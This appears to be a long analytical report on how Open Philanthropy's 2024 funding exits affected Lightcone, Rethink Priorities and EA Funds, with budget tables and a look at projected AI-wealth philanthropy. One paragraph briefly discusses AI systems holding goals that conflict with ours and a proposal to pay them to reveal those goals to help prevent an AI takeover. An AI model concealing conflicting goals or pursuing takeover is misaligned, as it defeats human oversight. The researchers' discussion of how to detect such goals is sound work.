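Habryka called the policy a blacklist. In his view, Good Ventures was excluding certain methods, associations and conclusions even among people who shared its goal of reducing AI risk, as Lightcone did. He thought this went beyond choosing fewer priorities. By late 2024 he understood the rule to cover any project involved in "rationality community building," even if most of the benefit went to AI researchers outside that community. He wanted Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk.

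Moskovitz replied that he didn't have time to evaluate everyone, so he needed broad rules. He also disliked the community's habit of "decoupling," or judging an idea separately from the other views of the person who holds it. He thought this made room for people with fringe opinions, including at events that rationalists did not run. He said he no longer wanted to learn that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. Habryka answered that listening to a person on one subject didn't mean welcoming them into the community, which he considered very selective about whom it respected.

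Evidence that Lightcone was effective would not have answered Moskovitz's objection. He wrote that he did not want to be responsible for the community "even if it seems to have positive EV," meaning even if he expected it to do more good than harm.

### Other donors and the chilling effect

Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy had refused to help pay for developing two grantmaking projects that Lightcone worked on, and that its staff had for years discouraged him from working on them, mostly in conversation. One was the system that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, uses to choose its grants. Lightcone had helped build the system, which had distributed over $100 million by the end of 2024. The other was Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone's own program, which it hoped would attract additional donors. He thought Open Philanthropy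 was largely responsible for how much the movement depended on one source of money.

Another participant found the refusal reasonable, since Tallinn already wanted to give and was the natural person to pay for tools that helped him give. Habryka conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" but said the discouragement had done more damage. Someone else thought the movement's senior figures shared the blame, because many of them had relied on only two big funders and had steered people away from earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate).

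Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka, and he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He had thought more large donors were coming when FTX appeared, and after its collapse he became fixated on the problem again. Berger had called the dependence on Good Ventures a "structural risk," especially for work on catastrophic risks. He planned to spend more effort advising other philanthropists, sooner than he had intended, and said Open Philanthropy was open to funding the abandoned areas if a new donor wanted to.

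Habryka doubted that this would work. He expected the staff to keep considering Moskovitz's reputation even when spending someone else's money, because the public would still associate the grants with him. He thought a very large new donor would do better to hire some of the staff away and set up a separate organization. Moskovitz replied that his power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and he offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board, though he remains on it.

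Habryka and Moskovitz came closer to agreement on the chilling effect, in which people avoid subjects that no rule clearly forbids. Habryka expected the exits to make people less willing to follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion. Moskovitz trusted Habryka's account of how people at Open Philanthropy felt and acknowledged that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions." He had not intended it and said he would try to reduce it. Berger agreed that his staff would lose the ability to make a non-trivial share of the grants they valued most, though he thought it too early to call the change "huge."

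### How Lightcone has funded itself since

Lightcone lost two large funders within about two years, so the exits only partly explain its smaller budget. It spent about $8 million a year before FTX collapsed and about $3 million a year by 2024. It also had to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about half of what it had received from FTX's Future Fund. In 2023 the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave it $1 million, which helped keep it going.

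The Survival and Flourishing Fund became Lightcone's main institutional donor, but about half of the people who recommend the fund's grants can't recommend one to Lightcone, often because they are friends with its staff. Tallinn and an affiliated organization provided $1.7 million for the FTX settlement, treating much of it as an advance on later gifts. Lightcone receives only half of what the fund's recommenders award it until it has in effect repaid $1.29 million.

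Lightcone tried to raise $3 million at the end of 2024 and got a little over $2 million. Additional money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 let it make an overdue mortgage payment without taking out a loan. Of the $3.1 million in donations it used that year, about $1.7 million went to LessWrong and other projects, $1 million to the overdue payment, and $400,000 to covering the gap between Lighthaven's costs and the $3.2 million it earned from events.

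When Lightcone appealed for donations in December 2025, it had less than a month's money in the bank. It needed about $2 million to continue as before in 2026, and expected to shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it could not raise $1.4 million. MATS, a program that had provided about $1.2 million of Lighthaven's 2025 revenue, was moving to its own premises. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations, enough for Lightcone to survive but not to maintain its usual work.

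Other organizations besides Good Ventures have worried about being associated with Lightcone. In 2025 Lightcone built a website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. The report's team asked it to publish a disclaimer saying that hiring Lightcone did not mean endorsing its other activities or its philosophy. Habryka also doubted that the EA Infrastructure Fund would support Lightcone again, because he expected the fund's new leaders to care more about such associations. Some people didn't think Lightcone was a good use of money. One donor who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give in 2025 because he was unenthusiastic about most of its new projects.

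### What a grantee would learn from the exits

In both AI and animal work, Good Ventures kept funding what it was comfortable with and stopped funding some of the rest.

| | Work the donors were comfortable supporting | Topics or associations they wanted to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 80,000 Hours received $6.6 million four months later | Lightcone became ineligible |
| Farm animals | Campaigns for chickens could continue | Work on shrimp and insects lost support |

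Focusing more on AI would not have helped Lightcone. It might have helped an insect welfare group, but only if the group had stopped working on insects. If the director of the hypothetical Weekend School read about the exits, she would have little reason to add another AI course. She would be more likely to cancel the lecture on shrimp and check who else was speaking at the summer conference.

She might cancel the shrimp lecture even if she thought the risk was small. Suppose the school gets $1 million a year from its largest funder, and she values the lecture as much as a $50,000 donation. If she thinks there is a 6 percent chance that the school will lose its grant over the lecture, her expected loss is $60,000 and she cancels. At 4 percent, the expected loss is $40,000 and she keeps it. Because Good Ventures did not publish its boundaries, she has to guess the percentage, and a cautious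 director will guess high. She may therefore cancel a valuable lecture that nobody at the foundation objects to.

This kind of caution could get in the way of AI safety too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion that people should find out what preferences AI systems have, if any, and consider paying them to reveal that their goals conflict with ours. He thought this might help prevent an AI takeover and was closely connected to research on digital minds. Another participant, Wei Dai, was skeptical because an AI would have good reason to suspect a trick. A grantee who avoided digital minds to please the donors might also have avoided studying whether such deals could work.

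The exits still gave AI a few indirect advantages. Good Ventures planned to increase its giving in existing areas, including AI, while keeping new ones out. Moskovitz also wanted to give AI safety more of his own attention. A researcher choosing between a conventional AI project and an unfamiliar cause would reasonably have seen the AI project as easier to fund. These advantages encouraged work on AI, but less than if Good Ventures had moved money to it from other causes.

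### The partial reversal of October 2025

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy said Good Ventures was now open to funding research on digital minds and on whether AI systems deserve moral concern. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-center work on AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. It would judge proposals in these areas case by case for the time being. Open Philanthropy was still deciding which of its programs should handle digital minds and whether to invite applications.

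Most of the work named in the update was about AI, and the update didn't mention animal work or the rationalist community. The original exits had affected both AI and animal work, but the reversal was more useful to people working on AI, so the two decisions together favored AI more than the first alone had. An organization that had dropped digital minds in 2024 to suit the funder could have found the funder open to the subject again 16 months later.

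Open Philanthropy did not consider the reversal a huge change, because it was working with more donors and expected to find money for the best projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. Lightcone Infrastructure's experience gives some reason to doubt this. That December, Lightcone reported that the staff who used to evaluate it still could not recommend it for a grant, despite the money from other donors. Those donors may have had no interest in Lightcone, or, as Habryka had predicted, the staff may still have been protecting Good Ventures' reputation when they advised other donors.

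## Rethink Priorities: losing animal funding while AI work grew

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, lost its main source of money for work on insects, shrimp and wild animals because of the 2024 exits. That year it spent more on AI than on any other subject, although three years earlier its staff had spent most of their time on animals. Open Philanthropy began paying for a new AI department in 2021, and the animal department grew alongside it for two years, so the funder did not simply move the organization from one cause to the other.

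Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018. Its animal welfare department studies questions such as which invertebrates may be able to feel and how farms could treat fish better. Its global health department mostly answers questions for foundations, and its survey team polls the public and runs the main survey of effective altruists. Its Worldview Investigations team, made up of philosophers and modelers, compares causes, for example by estimating how much a shrimp's welfare could matter relative to a person's.

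Rethink Priorities (2022) said it worked on so many causes because its leaders were very uncertain which mattered most, expected diminishing returns from specializing, and thought much of the money available for one cause could not move to another. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, had long ranked AI first.

### An AI department on commission

In July 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a $612,185 contract for research on AI governance, the rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. It hoped the results would inform its AI policy grants. In its 2021 report, published that November, Rethink Priorities planned a team that would take on AI governance projects "on behalf of Open Philanthropy." In March 2022, Open Philanthropy added $2.7 million over two years to expand the research. Rethink Priorities' longtermism department, which housed the AI team, grew from three people to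 19 during 2022, counting fellows and temporary staff.

This is closer to a direct request than anything in the earlier cases, but the funder was asking for additional work, and there is no sign that it asked Rethink Priorities to drop anything. The first contract came 16 months before ChatGPT's release, so the release can't explain how the department began. Rethink Priorities also had its own interest in the subject. It said in 2022 that Open Philanthropy, other users of its research and its own judgment together guided the team's priorities. If its funder had had no view on causes, Rethink Priorities might still have started an AI team, but it probably would have started later and been smaller.

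In 2023 the department became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works mainly on policy in Washington. A separate existential security team spent that year looking for founders to start projects to reduce extinction risks. It considered about 20 ideas, then decided to run projects itself.

Rethink Priorities also supports AI work through its special projects program, which began in 2022. The program handles payroll, hiring and donations for outside groups, which pay a fee. These groups include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Epoch, which forecasts AI progress. In a fundraising appeal by Rethink Priorities (2023), Wildeford estimated that the organization, together with IAPS, Apollo and Epoch, employed 40 people working to reduce existential risk from AI, or between 3 and 10 percent of the world total.

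### What the exits cost

In November 2024, Rethink Priorities told donors that Open Philanthropy had funded most of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy would keep its support for the core work on farmed animals at the same level after leaving those two areas.

The Navigation Fund, a foundation that doesn't present itself as part of effective altruism, committed to sustaining the insect work through 2026. Nobody made a similar commitment to the work on shrimp and other invertebrates or on wild animals. The animal department wanted to raise $920,000 to keep its team of nine and hold at least a year's funding in reserve. Its unfunded ideas included $100,000 of experiments to find the most humane pesticides and a $150,000 study of birth control for rodents, birds and wild boars in cities.

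A staff member thought the exits had also cost Rethink Priorities significant funding for research on digital sentience, but called this speculative. Other donors had replaced some of the money without promising long-term support.

Rethink Priorities had expected some of this. In his 2023 appeal, seven months before the exits, Wildeford wrote that it was preparing for less animal funding from Open Philanthropy because the funder's priorities were shifting, and he asked individuals to help replace the money. Rethink Priorities kept proposing new subjects that were unpopular with the funder, which an organization trying to anticipate the funder's wishes might not have done. During 2024, its animal department invested in piloting a new intervention for neglected animals, according to Rethink Priorities (2024).

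Much of the invertebrate work survived. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $915,000 on it through the end of 2026, more than half of the roughly $1.6 million its animal department needed to continue at its 2025 level. It had also found money to hire someone to lead its work on insects, shrimp and wild animals.

All of the $915,000 came from donors who had earmarked it for invertebrates. Rethink Priorities did not plan to add any of its unrestricted money, because it had little to spare and several of its main unrestricted donors preferred other uses. So Good Ventures was not the only donor with reservations about funding work on insects. One reader found the policy reassuring, because a gift for invertebrates could not free up unrestricted money for other work.

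### Spending by area

The table shows the organization's estimated core spending on each area, in millions of dollars. Each estimate is the share the organization reported for that area multiplied by its total budget. Core spending excludes the projects it supports for a fee.

| Year | Total | Animals | AI and longtermism | Global health | Surveys, worldview and other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
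| 2021 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2022 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 11.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 2025, without IAPS | 5.8 | 2.4 | Under 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

These figures are rough. The shares for 2021 and 2022 measure staff time rather than money, and those for 2021 add up to 109 percent, so the table shows them scaled down. Rethink Priorities projected the totals late in each year. For 2025, the table shows the cost of central operations divided among the programs in proportion to their size, as the organization did in 2023.

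Animals' share of Rethink Priorities' work fell most between 2021 and 2022, from more than half to 36 percent. Spending on animals more than doubled that year, but its share fell because spending on AI and longtermism grew about sixfold and spending on global health also grew quickly. Rethink Priorities chose to take on this other work, and Open Philanthropy's money made much of it possible, but the funding did not come out of the animal budget.

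Lost grants mattered more in 2024. Spending on animals fell by about $700,000 while spending on AI and longtermism rose by about $150,000, raising the AI share from 33 to 38 percent. If the animal budget alone had stayed at its 2023 level, the AI share would have been between 35 and 36 percent, so roughly half of the increase came from the smaller animal budget. The exits probably caused much of that fall, but perhaps not all, since they came midway through the year and the organization already expected less money.

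The animal share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2025, almost entirely because the 2025 figures leave out IAPS, which Rethink Priorities was preparing to spin off as an independent organization. If the AI work is also left out of the 2024 figures, that year's animal share is 40 percent. The figures can therefore support or undercut the claim that Rethink Priorities had become an AI organization, depending on whether they include IAPS.

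The sponsored projects make the AI total even larger. According to Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report* (2025), total income was $20.9 million in 2023 and $20.6 million in 2024. Total spending rose from $14.3 million to $20.4 million. Core spending did not grow in 2024, so nearly all of the increase must have been outside the core programs.

The audited totals also suggest that the core figure for 2023 is too high. Late that year, Rethink Priorities (2023) projected $11.4 million for its core work and reported $5.1 million of spending linked to special projects. Together, these figures exceed the audited total by more than $2 million. Part of the gap may come from sponsored projects whose money Rethink Priorities did not legally control, which its accounts exclude. If part of it came from overestimating core spending, the animal budget fell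 by less in 2024 than the table suggests.

Rethink Priorities does not break down its income by program, but its accounts show that at the end of 2024, even after the exits, it held slightly more money earmarked for animal welfare ($1.58 million) than for AI governance ($1.50 million). Sponsored projects held another $6.6 million, of which Apollo, Epoch and the Vista Institute for AI Policy accounted for 62 percent. Rethink Priorities can't spend that money on shrimp, so it is poor evidence that the organization preferred AI to animals. Its choice of which projects to sponsor is better evidence, and for 2026 it planned to look mainly for projects that reduce risks from AI.

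### One grant with two readings

In 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.1 million for the organization's programs on animal welfare, global health, worldview investigations, surveys and existential security, as well as for IAPS. The range of programs could suggest that the funder valued a broad research organization, but it may have been mainly paying for the AI work in the existential security program and at IAPS.

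Open Philanthropy did not say how the grant was divided among the six programs. The description of the grant fits an equal split, which would have given animals $350,000 and the two programs closest to AI $700,000 between them. It also fits a split in which those two received $1.4 million and the other four shared the rest equally, which would have left animals with only $175,000.

A breakdown would not settle the matter, because Rethink Priorities also has unrestricted money. If it had planned to spend $300,000 of this on global health, and a funder then gave it $300,000 for the same work, it could move its own $300,000 to AI. The grant labeled "global health" would in effect have paid for AI work. Rethink Priorities told donors in 2024 that, under its plans at the time, gifts earmarked for animals or AI would not cause such a shift, but gifts for its other areas could.

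Comparing what each department asked for with what it received would be more useful. Rethink Priorities said in 2021 that major funders had sometimes granted only a quarter or a half of what it requested. If Open Philanthropy had met the full request for IAPS in 2024 but only a quarter of the request for animal work, that would be good evidence that it was choosing between departments. Funding the same share of both requests would suggest that it wanted the whole organization to continue.

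Some earlier grants are easier to interpret because each had one purpose. Open Philanthropy gave $302,390 for a workshop on AI governance and, in 2023, $154,801 for research on security features in computer hardware. With the 2021 contract and the 2022 expansion, these grants total about $3.8 million for AI governance. On the animal side, Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Animal Welfare Research* lists $468,004 from Open Philanthropy in September 2022, much of it for poorly understood species. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Animal Welfare Field-Building* lists another $268,684 in February 2023 for work led by the entomologist Meghan Barrett. These aren't all of the funder's animal grants, so the totals can't show which cause it preferred. But the grants do show that it was willing to fund research on unfamiliar animals until shortly before the exits.

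### A new AI team after the old one

In November 2025, Davis's *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* set out a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026, assuming no growth and excluding IAPS. Two of the three new initiatives were about AI. An AI Strategy team would look for gaps in work on AI risk and help new groups fill them, and an AI Cognition Initiative within the worldview team would study digital minds. The third let departments share existing staff.

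One reader asked why Rethink Priorities wanted another AI team when its first, IAPS, was just becoming independent. Rethink Priorities replied that it and IAPS both thought IAPS could achieve more alone, partly because IAPS needed different operational support, and that there was plenty of useful AI work outside Washington policy. This explanation is reasonable, but an organization attracted by the funding available for AI could have given the same one.

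The budget makes it hard to argue that Rethink Priorities pivoted fully to AI. Davis thought the organization could make good use of $9.3 million, including $2.2 million for animal welfare, $2 million for worldview investigations, $1.8 million for global health and $525,000 for the AI Strategy team. Some of the worldview money would go to research on digital minds, but the largest item the worldview team described was $825,000 for comparing causes.

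The spin-off may have helped keep the organization broad. When an AI department leaves to form its own organization, its staff no longer influence the original organization's strategy, as the AI teachers who stayed at the hypothetical Weekend School could. The funder's money still adds to the movement's AI work, but it has less effect on what the remaining researchers study.

The timing of the AI Cognition Initiative looks more like anticipation, because Davis announced it seven weeks after Good Ventures became open again to funding research on digital minds. However, Rethink Priorities was already working on the subject when Good Ventures would not fund it. One donor had paid for a model that estimates how likely it is that an AI system is conscious, and the 2024 appeal proposed further studies. The change at Good Ventures may explain why Rethink Priorities now wanted to expand this work.

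### Why a dominant funder is hard to replace

Two years after FTX collapsed, one writer on the EA Forum argued that most effective altruist organizations could not diversify their funding in the short run. The writer estimated that the movement's funders gave about $778 million in 2023, of which $691 million, or 89 percent, came from Open Philanthropy. If organizations get nearly all their money from these funders, their average dependence on Open Philanthropy, weighted by budget, must also be about 89 percent. Any organization below that average has to be balanced by others above it.

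The writer thought an organization with a budget under $500,000 could still find a mix of donors, because one that small hardly affects the average. Above $5 million, the writer thought this would be "basically impossible." Rethink Priorities spent about $10 million in 2024.

The arithmetic is right, but it limits the movement as a whole much more than any single organization. If Rethink Priorities had raised its entire $10.3 million from the other funders, average dependence among everyone else would have risen only from 89 to 90 percent. Raising that much would have been difficult in practice, because those funders gave about $87 million to all causes combined. Rethink Priorities would have needed almost an eighth of that, while competing with every other organization trying to do the same.

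The 89 percent figure also depends on what counts as the movement's money. The writer left out $318 million from GiveWell because many of its donors don't consider themselves effective altruists. Adding that money lowers the share to 63 percent, if none of it overlaps with Open Philanthropy's.

Rethink Priorities also depended on Open Philanthropy as the main audience for its research. In 2022, influencing Open Philanthropy was the most common way it tried to have an impact. By mid-2023, Open Philanthropy had commissioned 78 percent of the global health team's 23 reports. Another donor could replace the income, but might not offer the same chance to influence hundreds of millions of dollars in grants.

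The writer on the EA Forum considered how an organization that gets half its income from Open Philanthropy could become less dependent on it. The organization could do without the funder by halving its budget, but it would have to give up much of its work. It could also sell its services. The writer recommended mostly accepting the dependence, while looking for new donors over the long term, spending somewhat less and doing some paid work.

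Rethink Priorities already earned $1.9 million from research contracts and other fees in 2024, about 9 percent of its income. In 2023 its global health team had argued that helping an ordinary foundation move from poor programs to fairly good ones could achieve more than finding slightly better options for Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. Neither funder was willing to back the idea as fully as the team wanted. Even so, by the end of 2025 the team had worked for the Gates Foundation, the Packard Foundation and The Nature Conservancy in Alaska, and hired three more researchers to meet demand.

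Open Philanthropy has since encouraged the global health team to find other supporters. It will match unrestricted donations to the team through 2027, up to $400,000. By late 2025 the team had raised about $100,000 in qualifying donations and had pledges for another $150,000.

Selling research works less well for the subjects that Good Ventures left. Foundations with large health budgets will pay for research on how to spend them, but few shrimp farmers want a report on shrimp welfare. An organization that replaced Open Philanthropy entirely with paying clients would have more diverse funding, but it would probably do more work on human health and less on invertebrates, and its research might become less diverse overall.

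The main reply to the EA Forum argument is that many donors outside the movement fund the same kinds of work. Crustacean Compassion, a group that campaigns for crabs, lobsters and their relatives, started in 2016 and didn't receive money from Open Philanthropy until 2021. Donors using Effektiv Spenden, a German platform for effective charities, gave €19 million in 2023. The writer had asked who outside the movement would fund work on shrimp, wild animals or insects. A critic found the question odd because Open Philanthropy had just stopped funding all three and the Navigation Fund was supporting work on shrimp.

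The rejoinder is stronger for some of Rethink Priorities' departments than for others. Global health has many large funders, and the Navigation Fund stepped in to fund insect work within months. It is harder to find outside funders for research comparing a dollar spent on chickens with a dollar spent on preventing pandemics. The worldview team relied heavily on individual donors, and Davis wrote that few funders even within effective altruism supported such comparisons.

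Even where an outside funder helped, Rethink Priorities went from depending on one large funder to depending on another. The Navigation Fund's commitment to the insect work ends at the end of December 2026.

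## EA Funds: from the Long-Term Future Fund to the Transformative AI Fund

People whose projects no large foundation wants to support can still apply to a regranting fund. Donors pay into a pool, anyone can apply for money, and a few managers decide who gets how much. EA Funds ran four of these pools, for animal welfare, global health, movement infrastructure and the long-term future, and moved over $35 million through them in 2022. In August 2026 it replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a fund for AI.

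Regranting should reduce a large funder's influence, because it adds other people's money and has a second group of people judge applications. The second group can change how even the large funder's own money is spent. For example, if Open Philanthropy gives a fund $1 million, the fund's managers might spend $200,000 of it on projects that Open Philanthropy would have rejected. The second group doesn't have this effect if the same people judge applications in both places, or if the managers keep asking themselves what the large funder would think. Both were partly true of EA Funds until 2023.

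### The separation of 2023

Asya Bergal became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy's movement-building team two months later. Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, joined the same team in November 2022. Claire Zabel supervised both of them there. She also sat on the board of Effective Ventures, which EA Funds belonged to, and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds.

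Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year, and contributed a substantial part of the money the two funds gave away. However, most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from other donors.

In August 2023, Parikh announced that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy would separate. Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed some of the steps to him. Daniel would step down as chair that month and Bergal in October, and Parikh would meet with another board member instead of Zabel. The new rule covered only the chairs, so an Open Philanthropy employee could still help choose grants as an ordinary fund manager.

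Parikh hoped that EA Funds would come to feel "less beholden" to Open Philanthropy. Several fund managers had told him that they should give its views more weight in their decisions than either he or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds thought necessary. This is unusually direct evidence of deference or anticipation. The managers didn't feel independent even though Open Philanthropy had attached few restrictions to its grants.

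### The matching offer and its result

Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a matching offer. For six months it would add $2 to every $1 that others gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. It would not match money from anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel explained that matching such donors might make the funds more dependent on existing major donors. The funds also had to keep operating roughly as before.

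A fund that claimed the full match would get $1.75 million from other donors and $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would still supply two-thirds of that money, which by itself suggests continued dependence, but other donors now determined how much Open Philanthropy paid. Zabel also wrote that the match was not necessarily a strong endorsement of the funds.

The match was also worth less to donors than it appeared. Linch Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, pointed out in *Long-Term Future Fund* that the money came from Open Philanthropy's own longtermist budget. A $100 donation brought the fund $300, but if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent its $200 on equally good longtermist projects, the field gained only the donor's $100.

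The table compares the donations Parikh expected by default over six months with those implied by the matching money each fund had claimed.

| Fund | Expected donations | Matched donations | Match claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $720,000 | $1.75 million by December 21 | $3.5 million, the maximum |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $402,000 | About $750,000 by January 2 | About $1.5 million |

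The Long-Term Future Fund had claimed its whole match by late December, while in January the EA Infrastructure Fund (2024) was still telling donors that about $2 million of its match would probably go unused without their donations. Both funds raised roughly twice what Parikh had expected, so the match did little to change which one donors preferred. Donors already gave more to the fund whose priorities were closer to Open Philanthropy's. Many of them probably moved in the same circles as the funder's staff, but nobody paid them to prefer that fund.

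The EA Infrastructure Fund meanwhile proposed to focus on "principles-first" effective altruism, the approach the Centre adopted in August 2024. After losing a chair who worked for Open Philanthropy, the fund moved away from that funder's specialty but struggled to find donors to pay for the change.

Open Philanthropy lists two grants to EA Funds after May 2023, totaling $5,026,513. That is close to the sum of the two matches in the table, so these grants probably include most of the matching money.

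### Why the old managers left

In August 2026, Parikh announced in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers were stepping back. The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000. It still had about $3.7 million, so a lack of money wasn't why it closed.

Parikh gave his own reasons and warned that his colleagues might not share all of them. He thought full-time grantmakers spend too little time doing the kind of work they fund to develop deep views about it. In his opinion, the AI safety field needed people who could notice and act on neglected considerations more than it needed additional hours of evaluation. He and other managers also had competing opportunities. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders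 choose grants together.

His third reason concerned the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had merged with EA Funds the year before. Many of the grants that most excited Parikh went to individuals or companies, or paid for work close to politics, and they created legal or reputational risks for the Centre. Over time he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider" around what the Centre could easily handle. Here too he was anticipating concerns, but they were the Centre's rather than a donor's. He considered the Centre's caution reasonable but didn't want to work within it.

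None of these reasons depends on AI being more important than pandemics or nuclear war. Parikh mentioned that many other grantmakers had entered AI safety since 2017, and that funders were asking how to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees, but only to explain why he and his colleagues could do something else with their time. He closed the fund instead of handing over its name because he thought its record mostly reflected particular people's judgment.

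### Why the new fund is narrower

Lowe Lundin runs the new Transformative AI Fund full-time. It mainly supports technical AI safety, AI governance, and related work such as forecasting and training. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000. Biosecurity and nuclear projects qualify only where they involve AI. The fund also considers some subjects beyond catastrophic risk, such as digital sentience, but expects few of its grants to go to them.

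EA Funds said it was restricting biosecurity and nuclear work because it saw fewer opportunities there at the time and its team had limited expertise. It gave no figures to support the first reason. The second follows partly from its hiring, since a team chosen for its knowledge of AI will naturally know less about pandemics. Lundin had led AI grantmaking at another foundation, and EA Funds was looking for a colleague who knew the AI landscape well.

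The practical change may be modest. Parikh wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund had already become mostly focused on AI risk over the previous few years, although its formal scope was broader. As with 80,000 Hours, the announcement partly made an existing emphasis official. Biosecurity researchers still lost a fund they could apply to, even if it had recently supported little work in their field.

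The Long-Term Future Fund's shift toward AI is some evidence that an organization didn't need Open Philanthropy's money to make that shift. In 2023 most of the fund's money came from other donors, so it depended on Open Philanthropy much less than the Centre did. Shared staff could still have influenced the shift, since Bergal chaired the fund for about two and a half years while working for Open Philanthropy. But she stepped down almost three years before the new team chose its scope, and the remaining managers had many reasons of their own to move toward AI.

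Donors who want to support work on all catastrophic risks now have fewer options. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that since 2023 it had relied on two grantmakers in this area, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview is closing its fund as well. Giving What We Can decided that its favorable assessment of the old EA Funds team did not apply to the new one. It approached eight possible replacements for evaluation in 2026, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready.

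### Who gave the seed money

The new fund's seed grant of about $1 million came from the Long-Term Future Fund. Parikh and his colleagues gave the new fund a quarter of their remaining balance, about $0.9 million by his account, and kept control of the other $2.8 million or so. The money therefore came from people who had donated to the older fund, not from a new grant by Coefficient Giving.

Some of those donations may still have originated with Open Philanthropy. The 2023 match is an unlikely source, because Zhang later reported that the fund had already paid out the matching money. But pooled money is hard to trace, and a grant that covers one year's applications can leave other donations unspent for the next.

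Coefficient Giving didn't provide the new fund's seed grant, but it may be helping to pay the fund's staff through its support for the Centre, which houses the fund.

Most of the old managers' share will go through Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there rank projects, and each funder decides how much to rely on each evaluator. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one funder is giving away $8 million and another $2 million, they pay $80,000 and $20,000 toward a $100,000 project they both want. If only the smaller funder wants it, that funder pays the full $100,000. The smaller funder therefore saves money on projects both want and has more left for those the larger one rejects.

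The first round was expected to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. Its funders include Jaan Tallinn, several anonymous donors and Dustin Moskovitz, who in 2024 had wanted no responsibility for the community around Lightcone. Moskovitz is now willing to give alongside other funders on a platform that Lightcone runs, though this doesn't restore Lightcone's old grants. One reader of Parikh's announcement welcomed Lightcone's decision to waive its fees on the old fund's money, but said the larger conflict of interest remained, because in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

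### An estimate of money that has not arrived

EA Funds justified the new fund partly by the money it expected the field to receive later. It cited *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), an essay by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. Her estimate starts with the value of three holdings in May 2026.

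| Source | Calculation | Charitable assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company valued at $850 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company valued at $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate of $20–40 billion, adjusted for the company's higher value | $60 billion |
| Total | | $370 billion |

If the owners give away 10 percent of this a year, the total is $37 billion. If the companies double in value and the owners give away 15 percent, the total is $111 billion, which Ransohoff described as closer to $100 billion. For comparison, Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity.

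The 10 percent is the weakest part of the estimate. Ransohoff called it fairly conservative because foundations pay out 5 to 9 percent of their assets a year on average, and donor-advised funds (accounts of money already set aside for charity) pay out 20 to 25 percent. But the OpenAI Foundation holds about 60 percent of the assets in her total, and it plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That minimum is less than half a percent of its assets.

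A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* noted that in the two earlier waves of great American fortunes, even wealthy people tended to give only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. The contributor also thought Ransohoff's figure could be radically too high or too low. At 1.5 percent, her $370 billion would produce about $5.6 billion a year, nearly three times what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. The new fund's argument can therefore hold even if the estimate is far off, provided that a fair share of the money goes to AI safety.

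EA Funds expects a shortage of organizations that can use the money. Before a donor can give a new group $5 million, the group may need a $25,000 grant to run its first pilot. Ransohoff thought the next 12 to 18 months would matter disproportionately for building enough organizations in time. EA Funds also cited Coefficient Giving's enlarged commitment to GiveWell as a precedent for spending early. One critic, in *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace*, doubted that large sums would go unspent, since American giving had grown by $30 billion in the previous year. That is a good argument about philanthropy in general but a less convincing one about a young field whose donors want particular kinds of research.

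### What AI company founders and staff have promised

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which made part of Ransohoff's estimate easier to check. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of donations.

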